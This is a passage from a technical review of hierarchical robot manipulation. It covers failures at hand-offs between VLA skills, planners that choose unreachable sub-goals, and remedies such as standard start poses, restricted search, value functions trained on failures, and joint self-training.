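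*MobiAgent* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a mobile robot has to throw away a soda can. Its pick-up skill grasps the can but leaves the arm raised and turned away from the bin. The component that checks each sub-goal accepts this result because it checks only whether the robot is holding the can. The next skill then has to start from an unfamiliar pose, and may fail as a result.

Testing each skill alone hides failures that appear when skills run in sequence. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), a skill for opening doors succeeded in 7 of 7 trials from carefully chosen starting states, and one for picking things up succeeded in 28 of 29. The same networks became unreliable when they started from wherever the previous skill had stopped. The two tests used different success criteria, so the size of the drop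 is uncertain.

### The arm, the image or the scene?

A hand-off between skills can change the arm's pose, the camera images, and the positions of objects. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, separated the effects of these three changes in simulation. They took ten skills that π0.5 performs well, formed 64 ordered pairs in which the two skills handle different objects, and ran each pair ten times. They then replayed the same 640 hand-offs under different conditions.

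| Condition for the second skill | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Alone, from its normal start | 98.0 |
| Directly after the first skill | 14.2 |
| After the arm returns to its start pose | 82.8 |
| Arm returned, moved objects invisible but still in place | 84.5 |
| Arm returned, moved objects physically put back | 92.8 |

The arm's pose accounts for most of the loss, and collisions account for most of the rest. In one pair of skills, the robot opens a drawer and then has to push a plate. Even when the arm started the push from the standard pose, it hit the open drawer in all ten trials. When Zhang and colleagues erased the drawer from the camera images, the arm still hit it every time. When they closed the drawer, all ten trials succeeded. π0.5 had learned a habitual path and followed it whether or not something was in the way. The open drawer barely affected three of the nine possible next skills,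 because their paths don't pass through it.

Wagh and colleagues studied ten chains of three skills in kitchen scenes. The skills averaged 79% success alone, but success in the chains fell from 88.5% after the first skill to 34.3% after two and 7.6% after three. Resetting the arm barely helped, because in their set-up it already returns to its start pose after every skill. Putting the arm, the drawers and the displaced objects all back in place raised success to 51.8%, while restoring only the drawers or only the objects achieved much less. Three independent skills at 79% would complete 49% of the chains, so restoring the scene brought success to about the level expected if the skills did not affect one another. These chains were the worst in the benchmark, and the average loss at a hand-off is smaller.

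### Can policies trained on single skills be combined?

Chen and colleagues tested this in *RoboHiMan* by training four policies on only the first stage of their data, the ten single skills, and then running them on 12 composed tasks. A rule-based planner gave each policy the right instruction for the current step of the task and moved to the next step when the contact between gripper and object changed, so wrong plans or vague instructions should not explain the failures.

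The third column of the table is a rough prediction that treats the composed tasks as chains of two, three or five skills and assumes each skill works as reliably as it does alone. The last column gives the results after the policies trained on all the stages, which include a few demonstrations of four of the composed tasks.

| Policy | Single skills (%) | Composed, predicted (%) | Composed, measured (%) | Composed, after extra training (%) |
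|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 59.0 | 25 | 28.1 | 39.5 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 75.9 | 48 | 0.4 | 33.5 |
| π0.5 | 50.2 | 17 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| π0 | 46.3 | 14 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

RVT-2 completes composed tasks about as often as it would if its skills succeeded independently. The other three policies almost never complete one, including 3D Diffuser Actor, which is the best of the four on single skills. Chen and colleagues don't isolate why RVT-2 is different. Both RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor use 3D information and predict the next key position of the gripper, so these shared features can't be the whole explanation.

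Some composed tasks also use only part of each skill. The policies learned to take a box of jello out of a drawer and put it on top, and to take a box from the table and put it in a cupboard. One composed task has the robot move the jello straight from the drawer to the cupboard. The robot then has to switch skills while holding the box in mid-air, a state that neither skill's demonstrations contain.

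After the extra training, π0 and π0.5 did moderately well on the four composed tasks they had seen and failed almost completely on the other eight. This suggests they learned those particular sequences rather than a general ability to connect skills.

π0.5 did better on a real robot than in simulation, completing 47.5% of the composed tasks with a rule-based planner and 17.5% without one. The rates fell to 27.5% and 10.0% when there were distracting objects, moved objects or people interfering. The planner on the real robot issued the next instruction only after the arm had rested near its initial pose for a while, so every skill began from roughly the standard pose. That may partly explain why the real robot succeeded where the simulated one scored zero, though the tasks and training data also differed.

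### Starting each skill from a standard pose

The simplest remedy is to move the arm to a familiar position before each skill, which raised the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' hand-offs from 14.2% to 82.8%. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses a classical planner to bring the gripper to a hover pose above the next object, and the VLA controls only the short grasp or release.

*SkipVLA* also gives a theoretical reason for short segments. When a policy imitates demonstrations and makes errors at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the worst-case cost over $T$ steps grows as $\epsilon T^2$, because one early error can spoil every step after it. If a task splits into $m$ equal segments and each begins from a familiar state, the bound becomes

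$$m \cdot \epsilon \left(\frac{T}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{\epsilon T^2}{m}$$

With five segments, the worst case is a fifth as bad, provided each segment starts fresh. If errors carry over from one segment to the next, splitting the task doesn't lower the bound.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiLo-VLA*, build a whole system on this idea. A motion planner takes the gripper to an approach pose near the relevant object, and a VLA then does the grasping or placing. The approach pose depends only on the object and the type of skill:

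$$T_{\text{approach}} = T_{\text{object}} \, T_{\text{offset}}$$

The matrix $T_{\text{object}}$ describes where the object is, and $T_{\text{offset}}$ is a fixed displacement from it, such as a set height above the object for picking. Wherever the carrot lies, the VLA starts from the same position relative to it. Because the estimate of the object's position is never perfect, Yang and colleagues randomly shifted and turned the start pose in the training data. When they added similar errors in testing, a policy trained this way showed no significant drop in performance, while one trained only on exact start poses did much worse.

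The VLA's input also includes as little as possible of the rest of the scene. It comes only from the wrist camera, and black rectangles cover objects that don't matter for the current skill. In a test where irrelevant parts of the scene changed, success fell by 15.9% with the wrist camera alone and by 29.8% with a fixed external camera alone.

In simulation, the full system completed 69% of episodes across 21 long tasks. π0.5 completed 28%, and removing parts of the system gave these results:

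- Without masking: 48%.
- Without recovery from failed skills: 8%.
- Without the motion planner: 0%.

The last figure doesn't show that every VLA needs a motion planner, because a policy trained only near the object can't be expected to cross the table. The recovery result is more interesting when compared with Wagh and colleagues' eight failed attempts. In *LiLo-VLA*, the arm returns to the approach pose before each retry, and after a failed placement it picks the object up again. Retries seem to help when they begin from a state that the skill was trained on.

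How LiLo-VLA compares with π0.5 depends on the order of the skills. When a task used the order from π0.5's training demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time and LiLo-VLA 78%, a difference that could be chance. With the same skills in a new order, π0.5 succeeded 0% of the time and LiLo-VLA 85%. On tasks of 9 to 16 skills, LiLo-VLA succeeded 44% of the time and π0.5 0%. The simulator gave LiLo-VLA exact object positions and outlines. On a real arm with estimated positions, LiLo-VLA completed 85% of 40 trials, but a person judged whether each skill had worked.

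### Separating approach from contact inside one network

*Long-VLA* (2025) makes a similar split without a separate motion planner. One network handles both the approach and contact phases of each sub-goal, and it also outputs a number that marks the current phase. During the approach, the network uses the outside camera and ignores the gripper camera, which shows little of use at that stage. During contact, it uses the gripper camera and ignores the outside one. In both phases it also gets the target's detected position. Masking one camera in each phase hides changes that earlier sub-goals made elsewhere in the scene, and a single network can still learn from all the data.

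On a real arm, Long-VLA raised the average number of sub-goals completed in a row from 2.3 to 5.5 out of 8 when sorting blocks, and from 1.4 to 2.8 out of 4 when cleaning a kitchen. To test the hand-off between sub-goals, the researchers moved the next object, changed the lighting and added distractors after the robot finished a sub-goal. The original policy's success on the next sub-goal fell by about 50%, while Long-VLA's stayed at around 80%.

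Zhang and colleagues found that erasing irrelevant objects from the image hardly mattered, which appears to conflict with the benefit of hiding them. But they used a different policy, π0.5, which was trained on a large amount of varied data, and they expect visual changes to hurt narrower policies more. Hiding an object from the camera also can't prevent a collision with it, and neither masking method puts a displaced object back.

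### Ending each skill in a good state

Another approach is to change how a skill ends, rather than correct the state afterwards. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee et al., 2021) does this during training. It pushes the end states of one skill towards the states from which the next can start, moving $T_{i-1}$ towards $D_i$.

*SkillWeave* (2026) achieves something similar without retraining the next skill. Near the end of a skill, the policy proposes several possible actions, and the system picks one that leaves the robot close to a start state from the next skill's demonstrations. It measures closeness by the position of the wrist, arm and fingers, so it could correct the awkward arm in the soda can example but would not account for an open drawer.

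Sometimes a robot has to choose an action with later steps in mind. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) describes a robot that opens a drawer and later has to close it. The system chooses a first grasp that keeps the handle reachable for closing. A classical planner faced the same problem with the crackers under the low shelf.

Training each skill on the states that earlier skills actually produce sounds more direct, but that data is hard to collect. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a fridge task with about fifteen steps, in which few attempts got far enough to exercise the later ones. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only 4% of attempts would reach the fifteenth, leaving the system almost no failures from which to improve its later skills. Wagh and colleagues collected 581 demonstrations from hand-off states, but training on them brought only a marginal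 gain, and using ten times as many did not increase it.

### Putting the scene back

Wagh and colleagues trained a separate skill to restore the scene when an open drawer or a displaced bowl blocks the robot. When a monitor detects that the robot has stopped making progress, this skill removes the obstacle, the arm returns to its start pose, and the interrupted skill resumes. Together with the extra training, this raised success on the three-skill chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. Returning the arm and trying again without restoring the scene gave 12.9%.

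Zhang and colleagues look for the obstacle before the skill starts. They run each skill alone, divide the space around the robot into one-centimetre cubes, and record how often the arm, gripper or carried object passes through each cube:

$$E_k(x) = \text{share of successful runs of skill } k \text{ that pass through cube } x$$

If an object that an earlier skill moved now occupies a cube with $E_k(x) \geq 0.05$, the system treats the path as blocked. It then either closes the drawer with a short hand-written routine or moves the object out of the path. The routine closed drawers 98.6% of the time, while asking π0.5 to close them worked once in 280 attempts. Each skill needs only one such map, so ten skills need ten maps instead of a test of every ordered pair.

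In effect, this measures a precondition missing from the planner's list of skills. VLMs were worse at predicting which hand-offs would fail, since they see the open drawer but not the path the policy will take, and they flagged nearly every skill that came after the drawer was opened. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulation.

Wagh and colleagues point out that restoring the scene can undo changes the next skill needs. If that skill puts a bowl in the drawer, the drawer must be open, and closing it would make the task impossible. The system therefore has to identify which changes the task needs.

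### Skills that undo earlier sub-goals

A skill can succeed and still ruin the task by disturbing something the robot has already done. In *LADDER*'s favourable test, the robot completed and later lost between 5.6% and 7.3% of all sub-goals across three groups of tasks. That is about a tenth of the sub-goals it achieved in two of the groups and a sixth in the third. Objects slid or rolled off, the arm knocked them away, or the gripper picked them up again.

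This kind of loss grows faster than the number of sub-goals, because every later movement can disturb every earlier result. Suppose each later sub-goal has a chance $u$ of undoing each earlier one. Everything then stays in place with probability

$$(1 - u)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

With $u = 0.02$, that is 82% for five sub-goals and 40% for ten, even if the robot never fails at a sub-goal itself.

On the Franka arm, completed sub-goals were undone more often with a planner than without one. In these cases, the VLA had picked the object up again 61.8% of the time with a planner, against 10.5% without one. Timing may be part of the reason. In the favourable test, the simulator waited eight seconds after a Franka sub-goal was complete before it sent the next command, so the VLA still had an instruction to move an object that was already in place.

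Choosing the order of skills carefully avoids some of the damage. PSP-Agent's planner is instructed to fill containers before open surfaces, since a later reach can knock an object off a plate more easily than out of a bin. Zhang and colleagues' system also plans the order. If the user wants a drawer open at the end, the system opens it last where possible, and reopens it if it had to be closed to clear a path. On 128 simulated tasks of three or four skills that involved drawers, running the skills in random order and returning the arm to its start pose between skills succeeded 29.7% of the time. Planning the order and clearing blocked paths raised this to 93.8%.

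## Why does a planner ask for sub-goals that cannot be carried out?

A planner asks for impossible sub-goals because it usually chooses them by how well they fit the task, with little information about what the low-level policy can do. In *LADDER*'s favourable test, the simulator issued the correct sub-goals, so the failures came from the skills and the hand-offs between them, but a real planner can cause additional failures.

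Suppose a policy receives goal images, and all its demonstrations end with a carrot lying flat on a plate and the gripper just above it. Given the instruction to put the carrot on the plate, the planner might generate a picture of the carrot balanced on its tip, which no robot is likely to manage. It might also generate a picture of the carrot lying flat with the gripper beside it, which a robot could do but this policy has never practised. Both pictures fit the instruction because they show a carrot on a plate.

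*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-way mismatch. The planner's sub-goals may be beyond the policy's reach, and the policy may have had too little practice with the kind of sub-goals this planner produces. Each level can do well in its own tests while the pair fails. Classical planners have the first problem whenever they lack the downward refinement property. A policy can also ignore a command it could have followed, but then the choice of sub-goal isn't at fault.

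### How unfamiliar sub-goals affect the policy

Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, prove a bound on how much damage unfamiliar sub-goals can do. Let $\delta(s, g)$ be the expected distance between the sub-goal $g$ and the state that the robot actually reaches when it starts from $s$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of sub-goals like those in the policy's training data, and $\nu$ the distribution of sub-goals that the planner sends. Then

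$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim \nu}[\delta(s, g)] \;\leq\; \varepsilon + L \, W_1(\nu, \mu)$$

The first term, $\varepsilon$, is the policy's error on familiar sub-goals. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the planner's sub-goals would have to move to match the familiar ones. $L$ limits how fast the error can grow as a sub-goal moves. If the policy misses familiar sub-goals by 1 cm on average, the planner's sub-goals lie 4 cm from familiar ones on average, and each centimetre of that distance adds at most 0.5 cm of error, then the average miss is at most 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 cm.

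The proof pairs each of the planner's sub-goals with a familiar one, keeping the average distance within pairs as small as possible. The error on the planner's sub-goal is at most the error on the familiar one plus $L$ times the distance between them, and averaging over all pairs gives the formula. Shi and Li then add up the errors over a whole run. The success rate they can guarantee falls in proportion to the mismatch times the number of steps, so the same mismatch can reduce success more on a long task than on a short one.

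This bound is a worst case, and a mismatch may do less harm in practice. The bound also holds only if $L$ is a fixed number. A network's output can change abruptly far from its training data, and the error can then be arbitrarily large.

Shi and Li's experiments show how the mismatch can arise even when the planner picks the right place. In one, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze towards nearby points on a route. The policy learned from recorded runs, with a later state of the same run as the sub-goal. A state includes the robot's posture and speed as well as its position, so the planner has to fill those in too. Success depended on how it did so:

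- A recorded state from near the route, moving in the right direction, gave 90%.
- The same kind of state with its position overwritten by the exact point on the route gave 77%.
- The robot's current posture combined with the position on the route gave 67%.
- Any recorded state from that place, whatever its direction of movement, gave 62%.

The ranking matches the one Shi and Li derive for the Wasserstein distances, from smallest to largest. They estimated those distances by argument and didn't measure each one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also explain that the robot stalled near the goal in one case because the sub-goal was a standing posture with zero speed, and the policy behaved as if it had already arrived.

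A test with a cube gives clearer evidence, because a policy that had learned to reach final goals succeeded 79.6% of the time when given only the final goal, but 12.8% when given intermediate waypoints. The waypoints themselves were sound, since a program that jumped from one to the next without using the policy reached the goal about 90% of the time.

Training the policy on the planner's sub-goals doesn't always solve the problem. In the maze, Shi and Li also tried sending the robot straight to distant *gates*, narrow places that every route has to cross. On one task, this lowered success from 96.7% to 84.0%. They then retrained a policy with gates as its sub-goals, so gates were familiar, but it still did worse than the same kind of policy trained on nearby targets (86.0% against 89.7%). Distant gates therefore seem to be poor sub-goals even for a policy trained on them. The policy needs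 a target close enough to guide its next few movements, and when Shi and Li held each target fixed for 25 steps, success fell to zero.

### Hi-LeWM: when the planner exploits its own model

A planner may also choose bad sub-goals because it searches with an inaccurate model of the world. A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes certain actions. A *latent* world model makes its predictions in compressed form. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and a predictor estimates the latent state that a series of actions will lead to. The robot then needs no trained policy. It searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoded picture of the goal:

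$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \left\lVert \hat{z}(a_1, \dots, a_H) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert^2$$

LeWorldModel, a compact model of this kind, uses the *cross-entropy method* to search. The program samples 300 random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples new sequences near them, and repeats this 30 times. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and searches again.

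*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper level to LeWorldModel, leaves the original model unchanged, and calls the result Hi-LeWM. The upper level uses *macro-actions*, lists of 32 numbers that each summarise up to 15 ordinary actions, and a second network predicts the state that each macro-action leads to. The planner searches for a short series of macro-actions that ends near the goal. The predicted state after the first macro-action becomes the sub-goal. The low-level policy is the original LeWorldModel search, which looks for actions that reach that sub-goal.

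Caselli and colleagues tested it mainly on Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The start and the goal come from the same recorded run, 25, 50 or 75 steps apart. The table gives each method's best result over the settings they tried.

| Success (%) | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| With a planner | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
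| With a planner, restricted search | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| With a planner, restricted search and staged execution | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

Adding a planner made the results worse at every distance, most of all at 50 steps. To find out which level was responsible, Caselli and colleagues ran an oracle test, replacing the planner's sub-goals with true future states from the recorded run. Success at 50 steps rose from 38.7% to 73.3%. The lower level could reach good sub-goals much of the time, so the planner was choosing bad ones. Even with true sub-goals, the robot failed in about a quarter of the episodes.

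They then compared the planner's predictions for plans of two macro-actions with what happened in the recorded runs. The errors below are mean squared differences between latent states.

| | After the first macro-action | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Real macro-actions from the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Macro-actions chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With real macro-actions, the model's error grows from the first prediction to the second, as expected when one prediction builds on another. With the search's macro-actions, the predicted middle is far from the recorded one, but the predicted end almost matches the goal. That end is closer to the goal than the model's predictions for movements that really reached it, so the search has probably found macro-actions on which the model is wrong.

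The planner asks for sub-goals that cannot be carried out because its search scores a plan only by its predicted end. The second network was trained only on macro-actions that summarised real movements, but the search can try any list of 32 numbers, including many that correspond to no movement. At 50 steps it tries 60,000 candidates per plan, so it is likely to find even a rare error that makes a bad plan look good. The lower level then receives only the plan's useless middle step, not its predicted end.

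The comparison of middle steps doesn't prove this by itself, because the planner could have found a different but equally good route. The oracle result makes that unlikely, and so do the pictures that Caselli and colleagues reconstructed from the sub-goals. The pictures were blurred and didn't match positions the block and the agent could reach.

The remedy was to restrict the search to moves like those seen in training. Caselli and colleagues encoded real stretches of action from the training data and stored the results in a bank. Each candidate $\xi$ now starts from a randomly chosen entry and adds a small random change:

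$$\xi = \xi_{\text{bank}} + \lambda \epsilon$$

The search can adjust the change $\epsilon$, but the candidate always stays near something that an agent once did. This raised success at 75 steps from 15.3% to 32.7%, well above LeWorldModel alone. At 50 steps, success was 48.7%, still below the 52.7% of LeWorldModel alone.

At that distance, *staged execution* made up the difference. The planner normally searches again every few steps and may keep changing the sub-goal. In staged execution, it plans once at the start, stores the sub-goals and moves to the next one after a fixed time, while the lower level keeps adjusting its actions. Success rose to 64.0%. Staged execution without the restricted search gave only 42.0%, so the gain depended on sound sub-goals. At 75 steps, staged execution did worse than replanning, probably because the planner couldn't correct a long plan that began badly.

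The gain at 50 steps is less certain than the diagnosis. The difference between 52.7% and 64.0% is about 17 episodes out of 150. Caselli and colleagues also report the best of eight settings for the hierarchy but the best of three for LeWorldModel alone, which favours the hierarchy, and LeWorldModel alone had a smaller search budget. On a second task, moving a cube, the unrestricted planner did no harm and raised success at 75 steps from 53.3% to 66.7%. The flaw in the search can arise wherever a planner uses a learned model, but how much harm it does depends on the task.

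### The same idea on a real robot

Caselli and colleagues took the design of their two levels from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). In that study, a Franka robot arm received one picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. With a single level, the arm failed all 50 attempts with a cup and all 50 with a box. Adding a planner above the same low-level model raised its success rate to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box.

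The single-level search failed at the task because the robot first has to move away from the goal. The score rises as the scene looks more like the goal picture. Moving the empty gripper directly to the cup's destination raises the score, while going back to fetch the cup lowers it at first. With a sub-goal that shows the gripper at the cup, every movement towards the cup raises the score.

To check this explanation, the researchers made one intermediate picture by hand for each task, showing the gripper at the grasping point. With this picture, the single-level search succeeded 80% of the time for both the cup and the box. The world model could therefore already predict the movements well enough, and the search had lacked a suitable sub-goal. The planner's own sub-goals gave success rates 10 percentage points lower than the handmade ones for the cup and 20 points lower for the box.

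The same study also contradicts the Hi-LeWM result on Push-T. With a larger model called DINO-WM, adding a planner raised success from 55% to 78% at 50 steps and from 17% to 61% at 75 steps. A bigger single-level model, with 98 million parameters, succeeded only 35% of the time at 50 steps.

Caselli and colleagues cite their smaller model as one reason for the difference. Another likely reason is that the Meta system restricts its search. It stores 4,096 recent macro-actions from training, starts the search from their average and spread, and limits each number to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values. This limit is looser than Hi-LeWM's bank, since a combination of ordinary values can still be unusual, but it keeps the search from going far outside the range the model trained on. Neither study tests the Meta system without this limit, so we can't say how much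 it contributes.

The number of values that describe each macro-action also matters. The Meta study distinguishes plans that can't lead to the goal, plans that could but include sub-goals the lower level can't reach, and plans that work. On the Franka arm, macro-actions of fewer than 4 numbers couldn't describe useful plans. With many more than 4, the plans made sense but often required the lower level to move away from its sub-goal first, which a search that follows the score can't easily do. Four numbers worked best because they led the planner to choose sub-goals that the arm could approach directly. This setting isn't universal, since Hi-LeWM did no better with 8 numbers than with 32.

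Caselli and colleagues also tried restricting the planner to a fixed menu of 128 macro-actions, which raised success at 75 steps from 20% to 34% but didn't help at 50. With a menu of only 16, the planner did no better than before at 75 steps and worse at 50.

### Estimating what the policy can do

These restrictions keep the planner near things that some agent has done, but they don't tell it how reliably its own policy does them. SayCan, from 2022, added that information. For each skill $k$ in the robot's library, it multiplied the language model's estimate that the skill is a useful next step by a learned estimate that the skill would succeed in the current state $s$:

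$$\text{score}(k) = p(k \text{ is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid s)$$

Suppose the language model gives 0.6 to picking up the carrot and 0.3 to picking up the spoon, but the carrot has rolled out of reach, so the robot's chance of grasping it is 0.1, against 0.8 for the spoon. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 0.06 for the carrot and 0.24 for the spoon, so the robot picks up the spoon first. The score covers only the next skill, so the robot can choose an easy skill that makes a later one impossible, as when it grasps a packet from above and then can't slide it under a low shelf.

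*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes VINE, a system that looks several sub-goals ahead and learns from failures as well as successes. People who record demonstrations by remote control often drop things or get stuck, and researchers usually throw those recordings away. Hi Robot's planner, for instance, learned only from what robots had managed to do. In one of VINE's tasks, inserting several plugs into a power strip, 218 of the 450 recordings were failures, and the chance of failure varied with the order of insertion.

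VINE's planner represents each situation as a *scene graph*, a text list of the objects and their spatial relations. It then builds a tree of possible plans:

1. Starting from the current scene, it proposes several next sub-goals and predicts the scene that each would lead to.
2. A value function $V$ estimates the chance of success from each predicted scene.
3. The planner expands the most promising scenes further and updates the scores of the steps that led to them.
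4. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the path with the highest score and passes its sub-goals to the policy one by one.

The value function $V$ is trained on failed recordings as well as successful ones. The target for the final scene is 1 if the recording ended in success and 0 if it ended in failure. The target for each earlier scene is the estimate for the next scene, slightly reduced. $V$ therefore approximates the chance that the robot reaches the goal before it gets into a state that it can't recover from. The policy trains only on successes, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

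Park and colleagues compared this with the end-to-end VLA π0 and with versions of the planner that had no failure data. The second task is packing a drawer. An object already inside may be in the way, and the robot can push it aside, take it out or leave it there. "New" means layouts or objects that weren't in the training data.

| Success in simulation (%) | Plugs, all | Plugs, new | Drawer, all | Drawer, new |
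|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, end-to-end | 47.7 | 26.7 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Planner with one plan, no failures | 48.8 | 24.4 | 61.6 | 45.0 |
| Planner with tree search, no failures | 50.0 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| Planner with tree search and failures | 61.1 | 42.2 | 75.2 | 67.5 |

The planner helped little or not at all until it had learned from failures. Tree search alone, scored by the language model's confidence, barely improved on π0 with the plugs and did slightly worse with the drawer. Confidence measures how plausible a plan sounds, but this robot may usually fail at a plausible plan.

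Failure data doesn't always help. When Park and colleagues trained π0 on both successes and failures, labelled by outcome, it did worse than π0 trained on successes alone. Adding failures to the prompts of general-purpose VLMs helped with the drawer but not with the plugs. VINE did about as well as π0 on four standard pick-and-place tasks, where there are few alternative plans, averaging 40.6% against 38.9%. VINE also builds its tree only once, before the robot moves, so its choice of plan doesn't account for anything that goes wrong later.

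A planner can learn about its policy without any new training. Hu and colleagues gave their planner a summary of ten earlier attempts at a task, which raised success on long tasks by almost 8 percentage points. Such a summary could record, for example, that the policy often drops a spoon when it grasps the handle. The raw record of the current episode hardly helped, perhaps because a single episode contains too little to learn from. The earlier attempts were at the same task as the test, so some of the gain may have come from learning about the task rather than about the policy, and the result doesn't show whether the summary would help with a new task.

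### Why a learning policy makes the planner's experience out of date

The remedies so far adjust the planner to a fixed policy. If both levels keep learning, the planner has to adjust to a policy that keeps changing. Suppose that early in training the planner gives a simulated walking robot the sub-goal of moving two metres forward, and the robot falls over after 30 centimetres. A thousand attempts later, the policy can easily walk two metres, but the planner's record still links that sub-goal with a fall. The policy is part of the planner's environment, which therefore changes whenever the policy improves.

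The simplest solution is to discard old experience, but then the robot needs far more attempts. Nachum, Gu, Lee and Levine (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed HIRO, which keeps the experience and edits it. In HIRO, a sub-goal is a desired change in the robot's state over the next ten steps or so, and the policy earns a reward for getting close to it. Before the planner learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded sub-goal with the one that best explains the recorded actions under the *current* policy:

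$$\tilde{g} = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i} \log \pi_{\mathrm{LL}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the sub-goal $g$ adjusted for the distance the robot has already covered by step $i$. The program tries only ten candidates for $g$: the original sub-goal, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the walking example, the relabelled sub-goal would probably be "30 centimetres forward". The planner then learns what happens after a sub-goal of 30 centimetres, which roughly matches how the current policy behaves. The correction is approximate because none of the ten candidates may fit the recorded actions well.

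Whether a hierarchy is worth this trouble depends on why it helps. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues studied simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates mazes and pushes blocks. They concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration. A robot that pursues one sub-goal for several steps gets further from its starting point than one that tries a new random movement at each step. Non-hierarchical agents did about as well as hierarchical ones when given similar ways to explore. This finding applies to robots that learn by trial and error. Most of the VLM planners and VLAs described so far learned from demonstrations, where exploration matters much less, so it doesn't contradict their gains on long tasks.

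### ORCHID: training both levels on their joint successes

Grislain and colleagues' system, ORCHID, trains both levels without having to relabel anything. The planner generates a series of goal images, and the policy produces the actions that lead from one image to the next. Both start from the same human demonstrations and then go through a repeated cycle:

1. Train the planner and the policy separately on the current data.
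2. From many starting scenes and instructions, let the pair attempt the task several times, and keep the first success.
3. Add the successes to the data and begin again.

In the new data, the planner trains on images of scenes the policy passed through, so it learns to generate sub-goals the policy can reach. The policy trains on actions that worked with this planner's images. Both levels learn by imitation from the same recordings, so neither has to estimate how the other will change.

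CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, measures how many of five consecutive instructions a robot can complete. Before any self-training, ORCHID averaged 2.69 and completed all five 29.2% of the time. After three cycles, it averaged 4.28 and completed all five 71.3% of the time. A fourth, longer cycle raised these figures to 4.52 and 77.7%, slightly better than the 4.35 and 74.9% of FLOWER, an end-to-end VLA about twice its size. FLOWER had much more data from other robots but no chance to practise in the simulator, so the comparison tests how the two systems got their data as much as how they were designed.

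Grislain and colleagues credit the improvement largely to the two levels adapting to each other. To test this, they retrained each level after one cycle on either the human demonstrations or an equal amount of data from the system's own successes.

| Planner's data | Policy's data | Average instructions completed | All five completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2.69 | 29.0 |
| Own successes | Human | 2.45 | 24.4 |
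| Human | Own successes | 2.86 | 33.4 |
| Own successes | Own successes | 2.89 | 34.7 |

Adapting only the planner made its sub-goals easier to reach but lowered success. A sub-goal image doesn't fully determine how to reach the sub-goal. The policy had learned from images in human demonstrations which approach or grasp to use, and the adapted planner's images no longer matched those in the demonstrations. Adapting only the policy gave most of the gain, and also adapting the planner added very little.

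With equal amounts of data, mutual adaptation raised the average by 0.20 instructions in a one-cycle test, compared with a total gain of about 1.6 after three cycles. Adaptation could matter more in later cycles, but much of the total gain may come from more practice data.

There is better evidence that the planner and the policy do specialise in each other. When the policy trained on the system's own successes received true images from human demonstrations, it did slightly worse on single tasks than the original policy (87.6% against 90.0%). After three cycles, the planner's own images worked about as well as the true ones (92.1% against 91.2%). In Hi-LeWM, by contrast, true future states had nearly doubled the success rate.

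Joint training doesn't always help. Caselli and colleagues also trained both levels of Hi-LeWM together and found no measurable gain. ORCHID needs some successes to learn from. In a block-moving task with only ten demonstrations of each skill, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten cycles, but it stalls when the initial success rate is close to zero. It learns nothing from starting scenes where every attempt fails, and in those scenes the planner most needs to change its sub-goals.

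## Why does the low-level policy do something other than what it was told?

A low-level policy can fail to follow a correct and feasible sub-goal because it has learned to infer the task from the scene. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot putting a carrot on a plate, the policy can predict each movement from the image without using the instruction. When the planner later specifies the spoon in the same kitchen, the arm may still go to the carrot. The planner-guided VLA in the Towers of Hanoi made a similar mistake with its first block.

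### How a policy learns to ignore the command

*APT* (2026) gives a short formal argument for why training allows this. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the command and $a$ the action. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the command remains for someone who has seen the image. Then

$$0 \leq H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \leq H(\ell \mid v)$$

The first entropy, $H(a \mid v)$, is the lowest training loss that a policy can reach from images alone, and $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ is the lowest it can reach if it also uses the command. The difference is the extra loss from ignoring the command, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about the command. If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene share one command and 5% have another, that uncertainty is 0.29 bits. With an even split it is 1 bit, and with a single command it is zero, so ignoring the command doesn't raise the loss.

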